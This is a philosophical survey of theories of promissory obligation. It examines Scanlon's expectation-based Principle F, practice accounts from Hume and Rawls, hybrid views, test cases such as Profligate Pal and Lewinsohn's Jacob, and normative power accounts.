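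Scanlon's reply works reasonably well for small favours between neighbours, who mostly do what they say they will. It works worst for the farmers, who need a promise much more because they have no other reason to rely on each other. Scanlon himself holds that people typically ask for a promise when they doubt the other person will have sufficient motive, and that the point of the promise is to provide one.

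### Confidence that feeds on itself

Encarnacion and van Roojen both defend Scanlon against the charge of circularity. Van Roojen takes the charge to be that Daniel's reason for belief is of the wrong kind. Daniel would like to be confident, because his confidence would bind Ruth, but wanting a belief is not evidence that it is true. Van Roojen first points out that Daniel would not be mistaken in forming this belief, since it would come true once he had it. That removes some of the worry, but the belief that Ruth will probably stay in bed would also come true once he had it.

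His main argument is that people reason in this apparently circular way all the time. He describes moving from New Jersey to Nebraska before mobile phones were common. He drove a truck, and his partner Jenny followed in a car because only he knew the route. They lost each other some way beyond Illinois, where they had stopped at his parents' house. Each decided to ring his parents, and their calls came about five minutes apart. Ringing made sense only if the other was going to ring too. He expected Jenny to call because it would make sense for her to call if she expected him to, and she reasoned the same way about him.

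The economist Thomas Schelling studied a similar problem by asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. Most of his subjects in 1960 chose Grand Central Station, and most chose noon when he asked about the time. Van Roojen concludes that if these choices can be rational, there cannot be a general rule against beliefs whose justification depends on what others believe about them.

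He then describes how Daniel's confidence could build up. Ruth decides to drive him and tells him so. People are generally supposed to tell the truth about their intentions, so this gives Daniel some reason to expect her. Van Roojen thinks F should cover partial confidence as well as full belief, and that the strength of Ruth's reason should perhaps depend on how confident she has made Daniel. A small increase in his confidence therefore gives her a small additional reason to come, which gives him a reason to be more confident, and so on. If both can see where this reasoning leads, they can reach its conclusion without going through each step.

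This does not work in the numerical example as it stands. If Ruth's announcement raises the lower probability from 0.3 to 0.4, Daniel's confidence is still well short of 0.6, and she still has no obligation. But van Roojen's proposal in effect replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual increase. Suppose the probability that Ruth will come is 0.3 plus 0.6 times Daniel's confidence. If he starts at 0.3, he should move to 0.48, then to about 0.59, then to about 0.65, and so on toward 0.75. That is now the only level of confidence that matches the probability, so the account does determine how confident he should be.

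The result depends on Ruth responding even to weak expectations. If she feels hardly any obligation to someone who barely expects her and a strong one to someone who is nearly certain, low and high confidence can both be stable again. The gradual version also implies that she has a weaker obligation to a sceptical neighbour than to a trusting one. Most people would not expect the strength of a promise to vary like that.

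Van Roojen considers another worry, that his argument turns every remark about one's plans into a promise. Someone who says he is going to the hardware store, then realises halfway there that he needs the auto parts shop, would seem obliged to carry on to the hardware store. Van Roojen answers that the listener normally did not want this assurance and the speaker was not trying to give it, so F does not apply. If the speaker was trying to give an assurance that the listener wanted, van Roojen accepts that some obligation may follow, but the speaker has promised only if he used F itself to provide the assurance.

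The comparison with Schelling's game has a limit. Once two people expect to find each other at Grand Central, neither has any reason to go elsewhere. Ruth, however, has a strong reason to go back to bed on Friday morning, and only her obligation counts against it. Grand Central also stood out in 1960 because people who knew New York could guess what others would think of. If the words "I promise" stand out in the same way, it may be because Daniel knows that people who say them usually do as they say. Van Roojen does not need to rely on this knowledge, since he starts from Ruth's stated intention. But for the farmers, whose intentions today are little guide to what they will do tomorrow, a known custom of keeping promises would be a much better starting point.

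### Deciding that someone else will act

Wallace and Kolodny anticipate a bolder reply, which they call the "power of positive thinking". On this reply, Daniel simply becomes confident, knowing that his confidence will bind Ruth and so prove correct. They object that people cannot form beliefs at will, without evidence. They add that F requires the promisor to *lead* the promisee to his expectation, and Ruth has not led Daniel to a belief that he formed on his own.

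Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, answers both objections by pointing to a familiar kind of expectation that people form without evidence. Someone who decides to go shopping this evening thereby comes to expect that she will, without having to infer it from noticing herself walking towards the supermarket. Cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it.

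Roth combines this view with an account of accepting a promise. He thinks Ruth's promise invites Daniel to decide whether she will drive him. By accepting, Daniel forms the intention that she drive him and communicates it to her. If Cognitivism is true, the expectation comes with the intention. The expectation is voluntary, because he could have declined, and Ruth led him to it by inviting him to decide. In the numerical example, Daniel no longer has to find out whether 0.3 or 0.9 is correct. He chooses which is correct, much as someone who decides to go shopping makes it likely that she will go.

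Roth has a good argument for the strange-sounding claim that Daniel intends something that Ruth will do. Suppose one colleague promises to meet you for lunch, and another promises to finish a report by three o'clock, which he can do only if the first gives up lunch to help him. You can't reasonably accept both promises, although you could consistently want both things, or want both people to have obligations to you. We should expect this if accepting a promise involves intending what the promisor has promised, because intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with one another. The proposal also explains why an eavesdropper who is just as sure as Daniel that Ruth will come has not accepted anything, since nobody invited the eavesdropper to settle the matter.

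An obvious objection is that Daniel does not control Ruth. Roth replies that people do not directly control their own future actions either, but they can still decide today what to do tomorrow. They can sometimes decide for others too. If you let a friend choose the restaurant on his birthday, he decides where you will both eat, and you go there because he decided.

The friend can decide because you are willing to go along with his choice. Roth needs something similar to explain how Daniel can settle what Ruth will do. He usually answers that Ruth cares about her moral obligations and that Daniel's acceptance creates one. If F creates that obligation, then Daniel can settle what she will do only because his decision brings an expectation that binds her. This is coherent, but anyone who doubted that Daniel had grounds for confidence may equally doubt that he is in a position to decide.

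Roth also allows that Ruth may have given Daniel authority over whether she drives him, as Shiffrin believes promisors do. That would explain how Daniel can settle the matter before F applies. But this authority seems able to explain Ruth's obligation too, in which case F would add little to the explanation. According to Roth, Shiffrin thinks we should respond to the circularity objection by no longer requiring an expectation. Philosophers who say that promisors can give such authority directly hold a normative power account.

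Another problem with the proposal is that Daniel cannot accept Ruth's promise if he is certain that she will not come, because he then cannot intend her to come. Roth concedes this about Scanlon's Profligate Pal, the friend who never repays his loans. In Roth's view, the lender can only go through the motions of accepting the friend's promise, perhaps to help him earn back people's trust.

### Hume and Rawls on the practice

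Philosophers who hold practice accounts explain Daniel's confidence more simply. He knows that people have a practice of promising and that participants generally keep their promises.

Hume argues that a promise would make no sense before people had established a convention. His account of the obligation has two stages, beginning with self-interest. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) illustrates the problem with two farmers at harvest. Whichever farmer helps first risks getting nothing in return, so both would benefit from a form of words that put the speaker's reputation at stake. Hume says that people who say "I promise" express a resolution and accept the penalty of never being trusted again if they fail. This gives them a selfish reason to perform, which others can recognize. Hume calls this interest "the first obligation to the performance of promises".

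Moral obligation comes at the second stage. People see how much everyone gains from the convention, and they begin to approve of those who keep their promises and disapprove of those who break them. Education and the efforts of politicians strengthen these feelings.

Farmer B can expect A's help tomorrow because A will need help again next year. This expectation avoids the circle because it does not presuppose that A has a moral obligation. Wallace and Kolodny excluded such a reason by stipulating that A has nothing further to gain. There are real cases like that; A might be about to emigrate, for example. A's self-interest then gives B very little reason to expect help. But if the convention has existed for a while, B can reasonably suppose that A has acquired the ordinary disapproval of promise-breaking, which does not depend on what B expects.

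The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between the claim that promises cannot exist without a convention and the claim that promises bind because of a prior duty to the convention or to its members. On its reading, Hume accepts only the first, since he thinks that promises bind through people's moral sentiments, like everything else in morality. It interprets Hobbes as accepting only the second, since he thinks that people can transfer rights to one another by an act of will, without any convention, but that their agreements bind only when a government makes it dangerous to break them.

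John Rawls accepted both claims. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), he distinguished rules of thumb, such as advice on good writing, from rules that define a practice and make certain actions possible, as the rules of baseball do for home runs. He thought promising was also made possible by the rules of a practice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he stated the central rule of that practice, that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold.

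A rule of this kind doesn't yet explain why anybody morally ought to follow it. Rawls's explanation is his principle of fairness. It requires people to do their part under the rules of an institution if the institution is just and if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers to further their own interests. When a promise is made under a just practice of promising, Rawls calls it a bona fide promise, and he derives the principle that bona fide promises are to be kept. (He also calls this a principle of fidelity, but unlike Scanlon's F it presupposes a practice.)

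On Rawls's account, Ruth's promise reassures Daniel only because many other people have kept their promises, including inconvenient ones. She has used the trust they built up, so if she now stays in bed because getting up is a nuisance, she is free-riding, like someone who enjoys a park that the neighbours maintain but never helps with the mowing. Although the lift itself benefits only Daniel, van Roojen identifies the benefit to the promisor as the ability to give assurance, which Ruth presumably wanted, or she would not have promised.

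Daniel's confidence is not a premise of this argument. In the numerical example, Ruth would have an obligation whether his confidence was 0.3 or 0.9, so the probability of her coming would be 0.9 in either case, and only a confidence of 0.9 would match it.

### Who has been wronged

Scanlon's main objection to practice accounts is that they identify the wrong victim. If Ruth's offence is to take advantage of everyone who upholds the practice, a stranger in another town who has always kept his word has the same complaint against her as Daniel. Van Roojen points out that the stranger could then expect an apology from Ruth and would have as much right as Daniel to forgive her. In fact, other people may criticise Ruth or urge her to get up, but she owes the apology to Daniel, and only he can forgive her for leaving him on the pavement. According to *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* (2014),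 critics accuse practice accounts of making promising too impersonal. Even if these accounts can explain why breaking a promise is wrong, they do not explain how the promisor wrongs the promisee.

A practice theorist might answer that the rules of promising can give Daniel a special position. When a footballer commits a foul, the referee awards the free kick to the other side, although every team has an interest in players' obeying the rules. Similarly, the rules of promising could let only the promisee release the promisor or demand an apology. That would explain why people who follow the rules treat Daniel differently from the stranger. But Rawls's reason for following the rules is fairness to everyone who takes part, so the moral complaint behind Daniel's special position would still belong to all of them. Passi, who finds the objection convincing, notes that some practice theorists have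 continued to look for an answer.

Shiffrin defines conventionalism broadly enough to include those who appeal to a duty not to harm people who have made themselves vulnerable by relying on someone's use of a convention. On that view, Ruth does wrong Daniel in particular, because he relied on her. But she wrongs him only if he did rely on her, so much of the explanation comes from the expectation account.

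### Combining the practice with Principle F

Wallace and Kolodny deliberately combine the two kinds of account. They observe that a form of words can raise an expectation only because of a social practice in which promisors tend to keep their promises and promisees expect them to. As van Roojen and Passi describe the resulting hybrid account, Ruth's promise first gives her a duty to do her part in the practice and not to exploit it. Daniel knows this, so he has a reason to expect the lift. His expectation makes F apply, so Ruth acquires a second obligation, which she owes to him. This obligation gives her a further reason to come and him a further reason to expect her.

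In the numerical example, the duty to the practice might raise the lower probability from 0.3 to 0.7, which is enough for F to apply. The hybrid thus gives Daniel a reason for confidence, which Scanlon's theory seemed not to provide, and it explains why he is the victim if Ruth stays in bed.

It explains this only when Daniel actually expects her. Passi describes an artist whose unreliable friend Abe promises to help her install a work at an exhibition. She accepts but does not believe he will come. Over the next few weeks he turns up on time for every appointment, so she begins to count on him and doesn't pay anyone else to help. According to Passi, the hybrid account implies that Abe has a duty to the practice but owes nothing special to the artist, because she had no expectation when she accepted his promise. Yet if he fails to appear, he surely wrongs her, not just promise-keepers in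 general.

Passi thinks that Scanlon would resist the idea that F could start to apply when the artist's opinion of Abe changes. If expectations could trigger F long after the conversation that led to them, someone who had once mentioned her plans might later acquire an obligation without knowing it. This is less likely in Abe's case, because he made an explicit promise and may well have noticed that the artist now trusts him. But if what matters is that he promised, it is odd for his obligation to her to begin only when she changes her mind.

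Van Roojen objects that practice accounts have a circularity problem of their own. Nobody can free-ride on or undermine a practice that does not yet exist, so the first people who made promises had no practice-based duty to keep them. If they kept them because they thought they had such a duty, they were mistaken, and promises became binding only after enough people had made this mistake for a practice to exist. Scanlon's account does not need such a story, because it makes the obligation depend only on what happens between the promisor and the promisee.

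The hybrid account has the same problem. Wallace and Kolodny bring in the practice because they think Daniel needs a ground for his expectation that does not come from F. Van Roojen argues that if F could explain how the practice began, it could have explained promissory obligation without the practice. They also cannot say that promising grew out of a similar but simpler custom, because they define the practice as one in which people signal that they keep their word *because* they recognise a moral obligation to do so.

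Hume's first stage seems to let other practice accounts escape the objection. His farmers, who are not confused about anything, keep their word because they want help with next year's harvest. Once enough of them do so, there is a practice for others to exploit. This implies that the earliest promises created no moral obligation. A practice theorist can accept that fairly comfortably, but Scanlon cannot, because he thinks that even two strangers with no shared practice can wrong each other by breaking their word. In any case, van Roojen's objection concerns how promising began. Ruth and Daniel live long afterwards, and Ruth can free-ride on the practice however it started.

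### A community without promises

If promises depend on a practice, people who lack the practice cannot make promises. Fred Korn and Shulamit Decktor Korn argued in *Where People Don't Promise* (1983) that Tongan society lacks it. Bergstra and Burgess later cited their claim.

If the claim is correct, promising is not universal, and people can live and work together without it. That fits Hume's view that promising is an invention, but it does not show that people who promise must keep their promises because of a duty to the practice. Scanlon can agree that some societies have no such practice and still maintain that anyone there who met the conditions of F would have an obligation. On a normative power account, the Tongans might have an ability they do not use.

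A more telling case would be a Tongan who deliberately assured a neighbour that he would help with some work, knowing that she wanted to be sure of it, and then stayed at home. If she was annoyed at losing the help but did not feel wronged, a practice theorist would count this in favour of the view that promises bind only where there is a practice. Scanlon could reply that where people do not treat such remarks as assurances, the neighbour probably never felt assured, so F did not apply. If she did feel wronged, the case would favour Scanlon, unless the practice theorist could show that the Tongans had a practice of promising under another name.

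Observers would find it hard to tell which description was right. People who say "I will come" out of politeness, to listeners who understand this, are not breaking promises when they stay away. But they may behave almost exactly like people who make promises and readily excuse one another for breaking them.

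## Promises without expectations, and expectations without promises

The Tongan evidence is hard to interpret because nobody can change one feature of a real society and hold the rest fixed. This is easy in an invented case, where we can remove Daniel's confidence that Ruth will come while keeping her promise, or remove the promise while keeping his confidence. If Ruth still owes him the lift when he has no confidence in her, the obligation does not depend on the expectation. If she does not owe him the lift when he is confident but she has made no promise, the expectation is not enough to create the obligation. If she owes him the lift in the first case but not in the second, promissory obligation cannot just be a duty about expectations.

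Such cases depend on readers' judgements about who owes what, and an expectation theorist has several replies, each with different drawbacks. He can deny that there is an obligation, trace it to some other duty, or say that what matters is what the promisee was entitled to expect.

### Promises to people who die

A castaway on a desert island tells his only companion where he has hidden his savings and asks her to promise to give them to his old sailing club. She promises, he believes her, and he dies. After her rescue she could give the money to a hospital, which would do more good with it, and nobody would find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in the mid-twentieth century philosophers used cases like this against act utilitarians, who judge each act by its consequences alone. The dead man cannot feel disappointed, and nobody else can lose trust in the companion.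 The same is true of a deathbed promise without witnesses.

A utilitarian can answer that she should give the money to the hospital. But her promise then has no weight, although the castaway told her his secret because he relied on it.

The case does much less damage to Scanlon's account. The castaway wanted assurance, his companion openly gave it, and he believed her, so the conditions of Principle F held before he died. The expectation is missing only when the time comes to perform. The castaway also wanted the club to have the money whether or not he would ever know about it, and Scanlon treats that sort of reason for wanting assurance as primary. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can harm the dead, but this is a problem for anyone who thinks the companion owes something to the castaway himself. According to the encyclopedia, James S. Taylor argues that theories based on the promisee's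 authority over the promisor, such as Owens's, cannot accommodate dead promisees either.

Principle F has a problem with release, because a dead promisee cannot consent to it. Suppose the sailing club has become a casino, which the castaway would have hated. Van Roojen suggests in a footnote that F might need a clause for when we know that a dead or absent promisee would release us. This seems sensible as long as it covers only people whom the promisor cannot ask. Ruth can ring Daniel, so she still needs to ask him even if she is sure that he would let her off.

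### Promises that nobody believes

In Scanlon's Profligate Pal example, Pal has broken so many promises that nobody believes him. He asks a friend for a loan and sincerely promises to repay it. The friend lends him the money but doesn't expect to get it back. Passi quotes Scanlon's verdict that "Principle F does not generate any such obligation". Scanlon admits that it sounds wrong to say Pal has no duty to repay, but he thinks the duty has other sources, such as gratitude.

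Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, finds this unconvincing. People do not usually show gratitude for a gift by giving it back. The lender could also tell Pal that he is not a charitable donor, that they are making a deal, and that he wants Pal to shape up and repay him. He would then be holding Pal to the promise while predicting that Pal will break it, which is a normative expectation without a predictive one.

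Scanlon could appeal to a better explanation than gratitude, which is that Pal took another person's money on the understanding that it was a loan. Keeping it might be wrong even if he had never promised anything. But this explanation works only when the promisor has received something. Shiffrin therefore changes Scanlon's Guilty Secret example. In her version, Harold gets Hedda to promise not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident. He so overestimates the scandal that he thinks she is almost bound to gossip, and he tells her so. Hedda has received nothing she could repay or be grateful for.

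Hedda might have a duty to keep quiet out of kindness, because Harold is anxious. Shiffrin answers this by supposing that the colleagues would not care about the incident and that Harold would calm down once they knew. Telling them might then be kind, but Hedda has promised not to.

Shiffrin also worries that this search for other duties could cast doubt on promises that Scanlon does think are binding. People who make serious promises often already have reasons of kindness or gratitude to do what they promise. If such reasons can explain away the impression that Pal's promise binds him, they might do the same for many of these promises. Scanlon can reply that his argument for F rests on the value of assurance. But he also used our reaction to the original Guilty Secret to show that the weaker principles were inadequate, and a critic could now explain that reaction away too.

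If Scanlon instead says that Pal has no obligation, it follows that people can escape promissory obligations by breaking enough promises. Shiffrin objects that someone with a bad record needs to be able to make binding promises to practise keeping them and to show that she has changed. Encarnacion responds to the problem by modifying Scanlon's approach.

Shiffrin suspects that many philosophers require the promisee to believe that the promisor will perform because they confuse this with believing that the promise is sincere. Harold can believe that Hedda means what she says and still expect her to give in to temptation. Shiffrin adds that some promises are implicitly conditional on the promisee's belief that the promisor will perform. Ruth might offer the lift only if Daniel is going to count on it, since getting up at five would be pointless if he had booked a taxi. Her obligation then depends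 on his expectation, but only because she made that a condition.

### Promisees who cannot expect anything, or do not want to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nick Leonard's examples of small children and people with severe cognitive limitations. Promises to them seem binding even if they cannot form the expectations that expectation accounts require. Suppose Ruth promises her uncle that she will keep his dog, but his dementia is so advanced that he no longer follows what people tell him. She cannot give him the assurance that F describes, let alone make him aware that she intends to assure him.

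The obligation is easier to deny here than in Pal's case. We could say that Ruth has merely made a resolution in her uncle's presence, since he can neither accept nor refuse a promise. Or we could say that she has a duty to care for him. But that duty would allow her to find the dog a better home if he would never notice, which the promise seems to rule out.

Alternatively, somebody else might accept the promise on his behalf. According to the encyclopedia, Albrecht holds that promisors can do this themselves if they are already responsible for the promisee. A parent who promises her baby a good education accepts the promise for the baby, just as she might accept a gift of money for him. Her acceptance doesn't create the expectation that F requires, because she isn't trying to assure herself of anything. She is also both the promisor and the one who accepts, so something has to stop her from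 releasing herself if school fees go up. Leonard argues that joint commitment theories also demand too much of these promisees, so his examples do not favour every rival of the expectation account.

Other promisees could form the expectation but do not want the assurance. In Passi's example, Kathi's aunt, a distinguished legal scholar, promises to help her prepare for the competition to become a magistrate. Kathi, who has no money to live on while she studies, does not want the assurance but accepts the promise because her aunt insists. Six months later she unexpectedly wins a scholarship and rings her aunt to say she is ready to start.

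Passi thinks the aunt now owes Kathi her help, but F requires Kathi to have wanted the assurance when her aunt gave it. An expectation theorist could say the obligation begins with the phone call, when the aunt learns that Kathi wants her help. But then the aunt could withdraw by speaking first when she picks up the phone. And when Kathi calls, she seems to be claiming help her aunt already owes her, not asking for a favour.

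### What the promisee was entitled to expect

An expectation theorist who wants all these promises to bind may say that it does not matter what the promisee actually predicts. On this view, Pal's lender was *entitled* to expect repayment, whatever he believed. But "entitled to expect" is ambiguous in the same way as "expect".

In one sense, people are entitled to expect whatever the evidence supports. This may cover Harold, whose fears are unreasonable if Hedda is discreet, but not Pal's lender, who has excellent evidence that he will not get his money back. In the other sense, the lender is entitled to demand repayment and to blame Pal if it does not come, and the other promisees, or those who speak for them, are entitled to do likewise. But saying that the lender may demand repayment from Pal is very close to saying that Pal owes it to him. The theorist has replaced a predictive expectation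 with a normative one, and a philosopher who thinks Pal's promise binds him directly could agree with everything the theorist now says.

Passi tries to explain why promises bind by appealing to the promisee's beliefs, without requiring him to expect performance. On this theory, the promisor intentionally leads the promisee to believe that she will wrong him if she fails to perform without his consent. If he freely accepts this "normative assurance", and both of them know what she is doing, she must perform. Pal can give such an assurance to a lender who is certain of losing his money, and Kathi's aunt can give one to Kathi even though Kathi has no use for it at the time.

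Passi requires acceptance because people do not always want assurances of this kind. Suppose a boss promises one of his staff that he will oblige if she ever changes her mind about sleeping with him. She should be able to reject the promise itself, not merely release him from it.

The theory accounts well for disbelief, but it requires giving up the idea that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints a prediction. On this theory, the lender's belief that Pal would wrong him is also part of what makes that belief true. This looks like the circularity that troubled Scanlon, and Passi acknowledges that he must show how his account avoids it. The theory also doesn't help with the case of Ruth's uncle, who would find it at least as hard to understand that she might wrong him as to expect her to keep the dog.

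Liberman (2022), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, finds existing theories too narrow and looks for something that belongs to every promise. Most theories, in Liberman's view, ground the obligation in some external or contingent feature. Liberman proposes instead that promising expresses a resolution. Resolving to do something commits a person to doing it, other things being equal, and publicly expressing a resolution brings the same commitment even if the speaker is insincere. A promise can therefore bind even if the promisee is dead, sceptical or confused. But Hume denied that a resolution can create an obligation, and people constantly resolve to do things that are nobody else's business. Even if Ruth's resolution commits her to driving to the airport, we still need to know why she owes it to Daniel to go.

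### Predictions, advice, warnings and threats

All of these cases concern promises without the usual expectation. Raz (1972) and Peetz (1977) objected that advice, warnings and threats can create expectations without a promise. Páll Árdal, who held an expectation account, replied in 1979. Scanlon can answer with the conditions of F.

Suppose Ruth advises Daniel to leave before six because the roads will be quiet. She has led him to expect light traffic, but F applies only to expectations about what she herself will do.

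A warning can concern the speaker's own conduct. Ruth warns Daniel that she will be drilling into the party wall at five on Friday morning. Daniel is delighted, because the noise will wake him in time for his flight. If she oversleeps and doesn't drill, she has not broken a promise, even though he expected and welcomed the noise. F gives the right result because she was trying to warn him, not to assure him. If he tells her that he is relying on the drill instead of an alarm clock, she may have to let him know when her plans change, but she doesn't have to drill.

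If Ruth threatens to have Daniel's car towed the next time he blocks her drive, he presumably does not want assurance that she will. Roth holds that a threat creates no real obligation, even when phrased as a promise, and that any plausible account of promising must exclude such cases. F excludes them by requiring the promisee to want the assurance, but this requirement also excludes the promise Kathi's aunt made. Requiring acceptance instead, as Roth and Passi do, works better across the two cases, because Kathi accepted her aunt's promise and nobody accepts a threat.

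Ruth's forecast that she will be driving to the airport still requires only care and a warning from her. The same is true if she tells Daniel, "I intend to take you, but I'm not promising", no matter how confident this makes him of getting the lift. Shiffrin imagines people who have no power to promise. She says every statement of intention among them would implicitly carry the disclaimer that Ruth makes explicit, that the speaker is not morally bound.

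F therefore meets most of Raz's and Peetz's objection. Roth's example is harder. Someone tells a meeting that she is promising Justin, one of those present, to distribute some reports by the end of the week. Everyone there may be equally confident that she will do it, but only Justin is the promisee. Scanlon can say that she was trying to assure only Justin. But suppose everyone needs the reports, and she openly means to assure them all. F then seems to give each of them the same claim as Justin. Yet if Justin later tells her that next week will do, we would normally say that he has released her from her promise, even if his colleagues are annoyed.

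### Reassurance without a promise

In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn argues that F itself is false because someone can satisfy all its conditions without acquiring the obligation. His main example is Jacob, who is in his last year of school while his country is at war. Jacob's father is losing sleep because he fears Jacob will enlist. Jacob wants to reassure him and could promise not to enlist, but instead he explains why he doesn't want to. He condemns the conduct of the war, mentions his recurring shin splints, and reveals that he has fallen in love with someone and that they plan to attend the same university and campaign for pacifism. His father believes him and stops worrying.

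Then the relationship ends, and so does Jacob's pacifism. He decides that the enemy is worse than his own leaders, hears of boots that would protect his legs, and learns that a close friend has died on the battlefield. He prepares to enlist and is relieved that he never promised not to. Lewinsohn thinks Jacob does not owe it to his father to refrain from enlisting, though he would if he had promised. His father's anguish may give Jacob a reason to stay at home, but he would have that reason even if they had never talked about it.

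A defender of F could say that Jacob led his father to expect only that he would not enlist *unless his reasons changed*. Lewinsohn replies that Jacob wanted to stop his father worrying, and so needed him to believe that he would not enlist at all. Any reassurance depends on background assumptions. A promise, for example, reassures people only if they assume that the promisor will keep it. If such assumptions had to be part of what the speaker assures the listener of, a promisor would be bound only to perform unless she broke her promise, which is no obligation at all.

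Jacob may have made no promise because he thought his father would not believe one, or because he was reluctant to give a parent authority over his life. Perhaps promising didn't occur to him. His failure to promise doesn't necessarily mean that he was holding something back.

The clause "unless he consents" is a better candidate, since Jacob never mentioned his father's consent. On one of several readings Lewinsohn considers, it means only that either Jacob will stay at home or his father will consent. Jacob has satisfied that, because he assured his father of something stronger. On another, it means that if Jacob did enlist, his father would have consented first. Jacob could have satisfied that too, still without promising anything, by adding that only a plea from his father could ever make him want to go.

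On the most demanding reading, the father must expect Jacob to stay at home unless the father consents to his leaving, *even if Jacob's independent reasons change*. Lewinsohn answers this with a second example. Jonah, an observant Jew, reassures his father that he will not go to a secular university. He says he prefers a religious college, and that a respected rabbi has ruled that Jewish law forbids anyone to enrol at a secular one without their parents' consent. Both later learn that the rabbi was mistaken. By then Jonah prefers a secular college, and he enrols without his father's consent. He had led his father to expect that he would need that consent, but again he had promised nothing.

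A defender might object that the religious rule was one of Jonah's independent reasons, and that this reason no longer applies. But if F excludes every reason except one that Jonah gives his father by assuring him, it is hard to see what that reason could be other than a promise. Lewinsohn thinks F could exclude all his cases only by explicitly mentioning promises. F would then amount to the rule that people must keep their promises, with an odd exception for promises that nobody believes.

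An expectation theorist can still insist that Jacob has an obligation. Lewinsohn imagines Jacob ending his speech by saying that binding himself on a choice that ought to be his alone would demean them both. Jacob would then surely be free to enlist, but his father could be just as confident as before. If that confidence is what binds Jacob, the extra sentence should make no difference. The theorist could add to F the condition that the speaker has not disclaimed the obligation, but this would give people the power to alter their obligations just by saying so, which expectation accounts try to do without.

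The example also weakens Scanlon's argument that nobody could reasonably reject F, since a caveat is so easy to add. To add one, Jacob would have to tell a frightened father that he was not binding himself to anything. Lewinsohn suggests that people have an interest in being able to reassure one another sincerely without either disclaiming an obligation or acquiring one, and that this interest might be a reason to reject F.

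Readers who feel that Jacob owes his father something may be thinking of a smaller duty. If the father has paid a deposit on university accommodation, Jacob should warn him while he can still get the money back. Scanlon's Principle L covers this kind of duty, which leaves Jacob free to enlist. The example is less decisive if Jacob says only "I won't enlist, Dad, don't worry", because many fathers would take that as a promise. Lewinsohn allows that people can promise in those words and that it is often unclear whether somebody has promised. For the example to be decisive, Jacob must clearly be giving reasons and not his word.

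In the table, "ordinary verdict" means the judgement on which critics of expectation accounts rely. F disagrees with it in both directions.

| Case | Does the other person predict performance? | Ordinary verdict: must the speaker perform? | Verdict of Principle F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castaway who dies after the promise | Yes, until he dies | Yes | Yes |
| Profligate Pal | No | Yes | No |
| Harold, who expects Hedda to gossip | No | Yes | No |
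| Ruth's uncle, who cannot understand | No | Yes, though less clearly | No |
| Prediction, or intention with a refusal to promise | Often | No, but she should give warning | No, but she should give warning |
| Advice about the traffic | Not about the speaker's conduct | No | No |
| Warning about the drill | Yes | No | No |
| Threat to tow the car | Perhaps | No | No |
| Jacob | Yes | No | Yes, unless the consent clause excludes him |
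| Jonah | Yes | No | Yes, on Lewinsohn's analysis |

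## Promising as a power to create obligations directly

If Hedda must keep Harold's secret even though he is sure she will gossip, and Jacob may enlist even though his father is sure he won't, it is natural to look for the obligation's source in the promise itself. Normative power accounts hold that Ruth bound herself simply by telling Daniel that she was doing so. On this view, his confidence in her often results from the promise but plays no part in creating the obligation.

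The idea is much older than the theories it now competes with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the Roman *stipulatio*, in which one party asked "Do you promise?", the other answered "I promise", and the exchange itself created the debt. Thomas Aquinas later held that people bind themselves to one another by an act of reason. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius compared promising to do something with giving away part of one's liberty. Murphy (2025) writes in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All* that most philosophers sided with Hume for much of the later twentieth century, but that the normative power view has since become perhaps the most common one, which Murphy thinks is a mistake.

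### What counts as exercising a power

Joseph Raz introduced normative powers into philosophy in 1972 by generalising the notion of a legal power. Someone who signs a will changes who is entitled to her property when she dies. Moving house also changes a person's legal position, but Raz does not count it as the exercise of a legal power. People move for all sorts of reasons, whereas signing a will has hardly any point apart from its legal effect, and the law recognises wills so that people can bring that effect about.

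Raz's general definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, has three parts. In the case of the lift, they are as follows.

1. Ruth's act changes somebody's duties, rights or moral status.
2. She intends it to make that change.
3. She is able to make the change by such an act because it is valuable for people to have this ability.

The condition about value excludes some deliberate changes in a person's duties. A woman may have a child partly because she wants the responsibilities of a parent, but she has those responsibilities because the child needs looking after, and she would have the same ones if she had wanted none of them.

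Victor Tadros distinguishes between changing duties directly and changing them indirectly, by altering the facts on which they depend. In Neil MacCormick's example of an indirect change, the tide is about to trap a man named Jones at the foot of a cliff. Jones could probably escape by sprinting along the beach to a path, but he waits because Macdonald has caught his eye and begun lowering a rope. Macdonald must now hold on to the rope, because Jones has given up his other way out. Ruth's promise might change the facts in this way if Daniel stops looking for a taxi. On a normative power account, however, she has an obligation before he does or decides anything.

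Ruth must still communicate her promise to Daniel. Raz defines promising as communicating an intention to undertake an obligation by that very communication. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers*, likewise observes that promising and consenting seem to require people to communicate their will. This explains why Ruth has promised nothing if she murmurs outside Daniel's door while he is asleep. But power theorists can require less uptake than Scanlon does. Shiffrin does not require Daniel to accept the promise. She recognises that he may not want to be in Ruth's debt, but thinks that being able to easily reject the promise or waive the lift protects him well enough.

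Promising is usually compared to consent. When Daniel tells a plumber to come in, he makes it permissible for her to enter his flat, which would otherwise be trespass, merely by communicating his will. Shiffrin asks why this seems unremarkable when the same feature makes promising seem mysterious. She grants that people can usually withdraw their consent, and that consent mainly creates permissions while a promise mainly creates an obligation, but she does not think these differences affect the puzzle.

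Orders are a closer match in that they create obligations. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, describes a promisor as communicating an intention to bind herself, and someone giving a command as communicating an intention to bind another person. An officer can therefore impose a duty on a soldier who never wanted it, while Ruth, by promising, can impose a duty only on herself.

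Murphy thinks the comparisons with consent and orders both fail. Daniel's right over his flat already includes the right to decide who comes in, so it needs no separate power of consent. He can also change his mind and send the plumber away, whereas Ruth has to keep her promise unless Daniel releases her. An army's rules are enough to explain orders. That leaves promising as the only clear case of a power that does not depend on social rules, and Murphy finds it suspicious that there is only one.

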